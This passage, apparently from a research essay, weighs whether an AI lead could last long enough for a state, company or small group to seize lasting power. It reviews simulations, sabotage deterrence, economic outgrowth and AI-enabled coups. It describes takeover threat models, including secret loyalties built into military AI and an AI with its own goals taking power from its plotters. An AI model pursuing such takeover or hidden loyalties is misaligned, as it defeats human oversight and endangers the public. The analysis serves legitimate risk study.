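Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and simulated twenty years of competition 4,000 times. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. In half the runs, investment followed productivity immediately ("fast capital"), and in the other half it adjusted slowly. The table shows the percentages of runs in which the blocs tended back toward equality and in which the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's.

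| Head start | Converging, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Converging, slow capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 24% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 22% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 20% | 58% |

Two blocs that start out equal reach a hundredfold gap in twenty years if the leader grows about 26 percentage points a year faster. The leader could then spend a tenth of its income on hardware, and that would be ten times the follower's entire economy. In the remaining runs, the lead grew so slowly that after twenty years the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how many runs converged.

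Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had a positive λx, meaning that AI progress was self-reinforcing. These runs took about ten years on average to reach that gap. The hardware loop produced it in another 80 runs, which usually took longer, and the loop between deployment and learning did so in only two. The deployment loop rarely produced so large a gap by itself because growing deployment soon used up the available hardware.

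### The assumption behind most of the divergence

Sytsma drew λx evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, 62.5 percent of which is above zero. Whenever λx is positive, the product λx × λz is negative, which makes βρ larger. The choice of range therefore guaranteed a growing lead in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs.

The other 1,500 or so runs are a better test of whether ordinary economic forces can make a lead permanent. Only 82 of them, about 5 percent, ended in a hundredfold gap, and more than half converged. This happened even though Sytsma's ranges for the deployment loop favor divergence. Both β and ρ run from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25, while the product of a negative λx and λz never exceeds 0.11. Sytsma acknowledges that there is no evidence for estimating β and ρ.

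A reader who thinks self-reinforcing progress is less likely than the model assumes can roughly reweight the results. About 78 percent of the runs with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap. If λx had only a 10 percent chance of being positive, about 13 percent of all runs would reach that gap, compared with 51 percent in the simulations. This estimate is crude because the size of λx matters as well as its sign, but it shows that the headline result mostly reflects an opinion about AI research built into the model.

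The lower end of the range has some basis in history, since Sytsma took it from studies of how fast the value of research fades, typically about 15 percent a year. The upper end comes from a forecast. Recent improvements in AI software have been equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. A 2025 study by Eth and Davidson suggested that automating AI research could make such progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma assumed a fourfold speed-up, which adds 3 × 1.4, or about 4.2 a year. Sytsma also assumed that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying by the follower, which reduces the 4.2 to about 0.5.

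Those two fractions are mostly guesswork, and the units don't match either. The calculation gives the speed at which the leader pulls away, but λx is that speed divided by the existing gap. The two are equal only when *x* is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. A constant advantage of 0.5 a year would widen the gap at a steady rate, whereas a λx of 0.5 would widen it faster and faster.

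The derivation also assumes that only the leader has automated its research, and Sytsma keeps λx constant for twenty years. Chinese models have recently been five to nine months behind American ones. If the follower also automates its research within a year, the leader is alone in having the speed-up for only a small part of the simulated period. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would stop growing at a large but finite size.

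Other assumptions matter less. For example, counting a fiftyfold gap as extreme would raise the share of extreme outcomes by only about one percentage point. Sytsma also found that a decisive advantage was still possible in a version where AI replaces people imperfectly. But the model leaves out alliances, trade between the blocs and any loss of control over the AI.

### Whether the follower could still intervene

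Sytsma next tested whether the follower could have prevented the hundredfold gap in the runs that had reached one. The follower adopted a policy when the leader's income was five times its own, and kept it until the end of the twenty years.

Under "full-stack denial," the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for it to expand its hardware. The medium version reduces β and μ by a fifth, tightens the hardware limit and lowers λx by 0.04. Under "ecosystem containment," the follower tries to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI, for instance through technical standards and purchasing rules. The table shows how often each policy prevented the hundredfold gap.

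| Policy and strength | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

In runs where AI progress reinforced itself and strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by only about a year. Strong denial worked more often when the follower acted earlier, succeeding about a quarter of the time if the follower began while the gap was still small. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force, and that a follower who waits for proof of a decisive advantage may act too late.

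The first column partly follows from how Sytsma represented the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but the positive values go as high as 0.50, so in most of these runs λx stays above zero and the gap keeps growing. A policy that cut off more of the leader's research might do better, but we can't learn from the model whether such a policy exists. The second column is based on only about eighty runs.

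The tests also give the follower a power that real followers often lack. In the chip industry, the leader's side controls the chokepoints, through companies such as ASML and TSMC. For full-stack denial, China would need to control something that American AI companies could not get elsewhere. The tests are therefore more useful for understanding what a follower would need than for judging what China could do now.

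### Is AI research reinforcing the lead?

AI developers already use their own models to write code and run experiments. This speeds up research, but λx is positive only if the leader gains more from its AI than the follower gains from its own AI and from copying.

Suppose the follower is seven months behind when the leader builds a model that doubles the speed of the leader's research. Over the next seven months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in fourteen months at the old pace. The follower then builds a similar model and doubles its own research speed, so it needs seven months to make the same progress. The gap in ability has doubled, but the follower is still seven months behind.

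A large gap in Sytsma's model can therefore correspond to very different lags. If two economies started at the same size and the leader's grew by 30 percent a year while the follower's grew by 3 percent, the leader would be about a hundred times richer after twenty years, and the follower would be almost eighteen years behind. But if both economies were growing explosively and the follower was on the same path seven months later, a hundredfold gap would mean that the leader's economy had grown a hundredfold in seven months. The model includes the gaps between the blocs but not their growth rates, so it gives no lag to compare with the time a leader would need to seize power.

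For the same reason, the steady lags of recent years do not by themselves rule out self-reinforcing progress. The pace of progress also matters, and it has changed little. On Epoch AI's index, leading models rose from 130 points in June 2024 to 150 in August 2025, about 17 points a year, and then to roughly 161 by April 2026, about 16 points a year. Because the pace was steady and China's lag showed no clear trend, the gap in ability stayed about the same, even though American companies had more chips, which should have widened the gap in Sytsma's model. This suggests that λx was still slightly negative in early 2026.

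That inference is weak for the period since then. It relies on released models and on an index of test scores, which doesn't measure productivity. One of its inputs is an estimate of how Claude Mythos Preview would have scored. More importantly, λx could rise as AI takes over more of the research. This could happen even though the best models of November 2026 fell short of an employee in Epoch's trial, because a model can make a researcher much faster without replacing them.

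Two features of AI development in 2026 could push λx in opposite directions. Experiments still take a lot of computing power, so even if AI can come up with good experiments, a shortage of chips may delay running them, which limits how much AI can speed up AI research. But developers use their best models before anyone else can, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If developers kept such models to themselves for longer, followers would have less to learn from and would have to do research with weaker tools.

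## Whether an AI lead could last long enough to seize lasting power

Kokotajlo and Sytsma modeled how a lead grows or shrinks, but neither worked out how long a leader would need to turn a lead into power that outlasts it. That time depends on the leader's aim. Defeating other countries by force would probably take years, because building the weapons takes time. Outgrowing their economies could take a decade or more. Taking over one's own country might take only weeks or months, because the plotters would only have to gain control of the existing army and ministries.

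### Defeating other countries by force

Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive. His main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition had weapons twenty to thirty years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks to the coalition's 31. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the old pace, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to the coalition's twenty or thirty.

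He thinks a lead of only months might be enough if the first superintelligent systems could disable an enemy's armed forces by hacking, before anyone had built new weapons.

The 100 hours of ground fighting were a small part of the time the coalition needed. It spent more than five months moving troops and equipment to the Gulf and over five weeks bombing Iraq, with weapons that had taken years to develop and manufacture. It also stopped after freeing Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein in power. A country three years ahead in AI would have better designs than its rivals, but it would still have to build the weapons and train its forces to use them.

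*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, draws on interviews with senior national security officials and experts, who often called this step the decisive one. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared an army that can't absorb AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. The paper proposes a measure called Compute Mobilization Latency, the time between a government's decision to use the country's computing power for a national purpose and when the computers are ready. This delay would be one of the few parts of conversion time that a government could measure in advance.

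Nuclear weapons are a bigger obstacle. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it could stop a nuclear power from retaliating. Aschenbrenner thinks it could, by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, sabotaging them with tiny drones and shooting down any missiles that were still launched. But such an attack would have to work almost perfectly, because a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. If a rival had five missile submarines at sea and the leader had a 95 percent chance of destroying each one before it could fire, the chance of destroying all five would be only 77 percent.

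Pruet and colleagues illustrate how quickly such a deterrent might weaken. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century's progress by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines was first deployed. That would upset every navy's plans. But it would take years, and a rival a few months behind would also be getting better at finding the leader's submarines.

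A lesser advantage could come sooner. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly," which would leave rivals at the leader's mercy, from "subnuclear dominance," which would leave their nuclear weapons intact. A cyberweapon that could shut down a country's power grid and banks would give the leader subnuclear dominance. The leader might win a crisis with it, as control of the telegraph helped Britain do at Fashoda, but a rival that could still destroy the leader's cities would be hard to rule or disarm.

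### Sabotage, deterrence and agreements

A rival could stop the leader through sabotage, without catching up. The AI safety researcher Hendrycks wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the AI data company Scale AI. The paper predicts that states will sabotage any AI project that threatens to dominate them, and it calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In its account, a rival would start with spying, then secretly corrupt the training of the leader's models. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling or power supply of the leader's data centers, and finally bomb the data centers themselves.

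One view is that attackers have the advantage because data centers are large and fragile. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and would still not protect it from hackers or disloyal staff. If that is right, the leader has to seize lasting power before its rivals notice and strike, which they could do long before they would catch up.

Sabotage works best against a project still under way. Once a developer has trained a model, it can keep copies of the weights in many places, and an attacker would have to disable most of the computers that could run them. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent, destroyed Iranian centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. A rival also has to know there is something to attack. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question whether AI could make major discoveries inside a data center with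 very little for outsiders to observe.

Whether the weaker side has reason to strike first depends on how AI improves. If progress is gradual, an attack would hurt the weaker country more than waiting would, but if a small lead could suddenly become decisive, waiting might be worse than war. The threat of sabotage is therefore most credible when the lead is most dangerous, though a sudden jump also gives the rival the least warning. Many cases will be hard to classify, because AI can be extraordinary at something like hacking and ordinary at most other things.

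Katzke and Futerman think a rival might attack because it believes it could keep the war limited. That belief could be wrong, and fear of escalation might also hold the rival back. American leaders had four years to attack the Soviet bomb program without risking nuclear retaliation, but did not.

Sabotage could also hit the wrong target, since a data center used to answer customers' questions looks much like one used to train a dangerous model. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to allow inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules. They also want governments to make clear in advance what would provoke an attack, and to build large data centers far from cities.

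Katzke and Futerman go further and propose that states agree not to build superintelligence. They see the race as a trust dilemma, in which every country would prefer that nobody raced and races only because it expects the others to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each country does better by racing whatever the others do. If Katzke and Futerman are right, reliable inspections could end the race. They expect inspections to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would sit outside the ordinary economy. That is doubtful while companies build the most capable models and sell them to the public.

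### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could also dominate others without attacking anyone. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the think tank Forethought asks whether AI could let one economy leave the others behind. If every economy grows at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. But Davidson expects growth to speed up once AI can do all kinds of work, because a country can then spend its output on more AI and robots, which produce more output. Most economists do not expect such a large acceleration.

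He illustrates it with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start and *k* sets the pace. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so larger economies grow faster. Suppose the leader produces 60 percent of world output and grows at 6 percent a year at first, while everyone else produces 40 percent and grows at 4 percent. After ten years the leader's share has risen only to 69 percent. It is 86 percent after fifteen years and 98 percent after sixteen and a half. If both sides started out growing ten times as fast, the same change would take about twenty months.

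In this example, the rest of the world reaches any given level of output eight years and four months after the leader. Once the leader approaches the limits of technology and stops growing, the others catch up in that time. The leader's overwhelming advantage is therefore temporary unless it uses those years, or the ten months it would have in the faster version, to take something it can keep.

Davidson suggests that a country could turn a temporary lead into lasting power by claiming space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system while it was far ahead would keep most of the resources after others had caught up technologically. In a 2026 Forethought podcast, Davidson and his former colleague Avi Parrack discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship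 rocket is in service. They also discussed whether the United States could use this capacity to lock rivals out of space, and how rivals might fight back. Rivals need launch capacity to reach space, so controlling it could matter even if the lead in AI itself were short. But collecting the sun's energy on a large scale would take far more than control of launches from Earth, and nobody has tried it.

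The leader would also need to start with more than half of world output. If it had less, the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and calculates that a similar gain would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, but a bloc might split. If 51 of 100 equal partners leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, and members who foresee this may refuse to take the first step. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold such a bloc together.

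Davidson considers the spread of technology the most serious objection. Getting the full value from AI requires factories, raw materials and workers, most of which are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell AI services to German manufacturers, for instance, and the Germans would be making the new robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid sales that make the country richer. Davidson thinks such an effort is most likely to come from an alliance that wants to exclude authoritarian countries, or from a small group that has seized power and can give orders to the whole economy.

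A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects technology to spread much less. The commenter argues that once AI systems do all the research, no human will know the secrets, so human spies will have no one to recruit. Even a small country could then outgrow the world, provided nobody attacked or boycotted it. The commenter puts the head start it would need at "Years definitely, months maybe." The argument applies better to laboratory leaks than to exports, since a buyer can take a robot apart however secretive its designers were.

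Davidson also considered a single company that has the only frontier AI and acquires $1 trillion worth of factories and robots, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company expects to lose its monopoly in nine months, its factories and robots have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world, because nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. He first estimated that they would double about once a year, in which case the company would need more than eight and a half years. He later came to think faster doubling was more plausible, because the company's AI might by then have improved far beyond the human level. Meanwhile, a government would see a private company building more industry than the country itself had.

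### Taking power at home

A coup needs much less new equipment than a conquest. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove the main safeguard against one, a would-be dictator's need for other people's cooperation. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow gave up after three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. AI systems that controlled drones or police robots would not refuse unless someone had trained them to.

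Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about three situations. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI openly loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into models that the army later adopts. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

Seizing power at home can be quick even without AI. Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and could make laws without parliament less than eight weeks later. But the estimate of weeks or months applies only if the armed forces already depend on AI, or if hacking and manipulation are enough by themselves. If soldiers still do most of the fighting, a dictator who wants to replace them with robots has to wait for factories to build them, which could take years.

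A foreign rival's lag matters less for a coup than for conquest. Chinese AI as good as America's would do little to help an American court or legislature resist a president with robot police. The courts and legislators would need AI as good as the president's, or at least help from people who have it. What matters is the gap between the plotters and everyone else in the country, which can be wide even when several companies have equally capable AI. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for three and a half months before the public could use a model of that ability. Nothing suggests that this model could have carried out a coup, but a plot that needed three months would fit into such a delay.

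Someone who has used an AI lead to build secret loyalties into military systems no longer needs the lead to seize power. Once an army has installed drones that secretly obey one person, that person can wait until everyone else has equally good AI and still order the drones to act. The advantage then comes from control of systems already in use, as Bell's came from its telephone network long after its patents had expired.

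Regulation could help if it came early. Legislators could require outside experts to inspect models for hidden loyalties, require military AI to put the law above any individual's orders, and give the courts, opposition parties and several agencies access to the same systems as the president. Governments can move fast when they want to, as the United States did when it took over the telephones in 1918. But if the head of government is leading the attempt to seize power, he may also control the regulators.

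Wider access to AI probably reduces the risk of a takeover from the top but increases the risk of sabotage by smaller groups. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* predicts that other developers will soon match Mythos Preview's hacking ability and that open models will eventually follow, which could let a smaller group disrupt a government at a critical moment. Replacing a government is harder than disrupting it, because the new rulers also have to get people to obey.

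The plotters would also have to trust their AI. A reader of the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that people who use AI to seize power can't easily use other people to keep that AI in check. An AI with its own goals could take the power instead. Cautious plotters might want more time to test their systems, which would lengthen the conversion time, but plotters afraid of losing their chance might not wait.

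### Keeping power after the lead is gone

Dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, when his officers or subjects turned on him, or when a foreign army defeated him. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could remove nearly all the threats from inside the country, through mass surveillance, very accurate lie detection and a robot army that never rebels. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) explains how a regime could also outlive its founders. The regime could store its goals as digital data, keep copies in many places so that errors are easy to correct, and have AI systems enforce those goals. If no outside enemy were strong enough to threaten it, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more.

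The argument assumes that developers can make AI reliably follow the goals it is given, which they can't yet do. It also assumes that the regime has already dealt with its foreign rivals. A dictator whose country is six months ahead in AI would soon face rivals with the same technology. They might want to overthrow him or be using the technology to control their own populations.

Foreign rivals, however, often leave a dictatorship alone. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 without leading the world in any important technology, helped by a powerful ally and later by nuclear weapons. Power over one country can therefore last long after a technological lead has ended. A country that dominates others usually has to keep them from rebuilding their strength, so its power depends much more on staying ahead or holding a chokepoint.

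A coup could also be the first step toward outgrowing or defeating everyone else, even if the original lead was too short for either. A group that had taken over the United States could stop the exports that Davidson expects to spread American technology, and this might turn a lead of months into one of years.

### Whether AI takes effect too slowly

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any of this could happen in months. They see AI as a "normal technology," like electricity or the internet, which people will adopt gradually and can keep under control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their joint work, Narayanan expected its transformative effects to unfold "over decades." Organizations have to learn what AI can do reliably, change how their people work and satisfy their regulators, and they adopt it most slowly where mistakes could kill someone.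 In Ding's account of earlier industrial revolutions, the benefits also arrived decades after the invention.

Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, extends this to AI that improves itself. Many limits on what AI can do lie outside the system, so redesigning the system does not remove them. An AI that became far more intelligent overnight would still have to wait for a clinical trial to finish or a factory to open.

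In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, members of the AI Futures Project reply that they expect much faster progress. They predict that within two to ten years AI will begin a cycle of self-improvement, ending in models so capable that the estimates their opponents have made of what AI can't do will no longer hold. Such models would weaken some of the external limits, for instance if they could design better robots or find a way to avoid a slow experiment. Other limits would remain, because steel would still take time to cool and ships would still take time to cross oceans.

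Slow adoption matters most for outgrowing the world, which requires changing most of an economy. It also delays conquest, as Danzig's remark about the feast suggests. It hinders a coup less, because a coup needs only a few organizations. Armies and police forces may adopt AI slowly, but hackers don't have to wait for their victims to adopt AI, because government offices and power plants already run on computers. Slow adoption can even help an attacker if the defenders take years to install better protection.

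In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it a continuation of past technologies. If AI is not comparable to electricity, how quickly electricity changed things is a poor guide to how quickly AI will. A simple calculation shows how much the choice of past cases can matter.

### How the choice of past cases changes the odds

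Suppose leads end at a constant rate, so that a year-old lead is no more likely to end next month than a new one. The chance that a lead lasts longer than *T* is then e^(−*T*/*m*), where *m* is the average length of a lead. Three values of *m* drawn from history give very different results: about seven months, which is how far Chinese AI models were behind American ones from 2023 to 2025; about four years, the length of the American nuclear monopoly; and thirty years, a typical time for a dominant company or country to have stayed in first place.

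| Time the leader needs | Average lead of 7 months | Average lead of 4 years | Average lead of 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 65% | 94% | 99% |
| 12 months | 18% | 78% | 97% |
| 24 months | 3% | 61% | 94% |
| 10 years | Almost 0% | 8% | 72% |

For a plan that takes two years, the chance of having enough time ranges from 3 to 94 percent, depending on whether the lead is compared to those of recent AI models or to IBM's. That choice alone could lead two people who agree on everything about AI to opposite conclusions. It matters much less for a plan that takes three months, since even the shortest average lead gives better-than-even odds of having enough time. The shortness of AI leads is therefore little reassurance to someone mainly worried about a coup.

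The thirty-year column is the least useful of the three because it describes how long a company stayed dominant rather than how long its technology stayed ahead. IBM's rivals could match most of its machines within a few years. The column would apply only to a chokepoint that lasted thirty years.

The constant rate assumed in the seven-month column doesn't fit the record of AI leads. It implies that 44 percent of leads would end within four months and 14 percent would last longer than fourteen. By Epoch AI's measurements, the lags between American models and the Chinese models that matched them have all fallen between about four and fourteen months since 2023. Leads of that length would almost certainly have given a three-month plan enough time, but would have been too short for a two-year plan. However, there have been only about eight such leads, all with released models, and the next one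 could be different if AI begins to improve itself or a country keeps its best AI secret.

A single company has less time to use its lead than its country does. Since late 2024, another American company has matched each record in a little over two months on average. By the same formula, a company's lead would have about a 27 percent chance of lasting three months and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a year. A company would improve these odds by secretly using a model before releasing it.

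Leaders may also get several chances. If each lead has an 18 percent chance of lasting a year, the chance that at least one of five does is 63 percent. This matters only if someone is ready to exploit the long lead when it comes, and nobody can know at the start of a lead how long it will last.

The formula also treats the time a plan needs and the length of the lead as unrelated. Faster AI research could shorten both, as Kokotajlo found when he corrected his model. It would therefore be a mistake to combine a three-month plan that assumes explosive progress with lags from a period when progress was slower.

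Even with enough time, a seizure of power would succeed only if the AI were capable enough, someone were willing to use it this way, and rivals, officials and the leader's own staff failed to stop it. If a plan with enough time had a one-in-five chance of working, the nuclear column's 78 percent for a one-year plan would fall to 16 percent. The one-in-five figure is invented, and history gives little basis for a better estimate, because no one has yet tried to take over a country or the world with AI.
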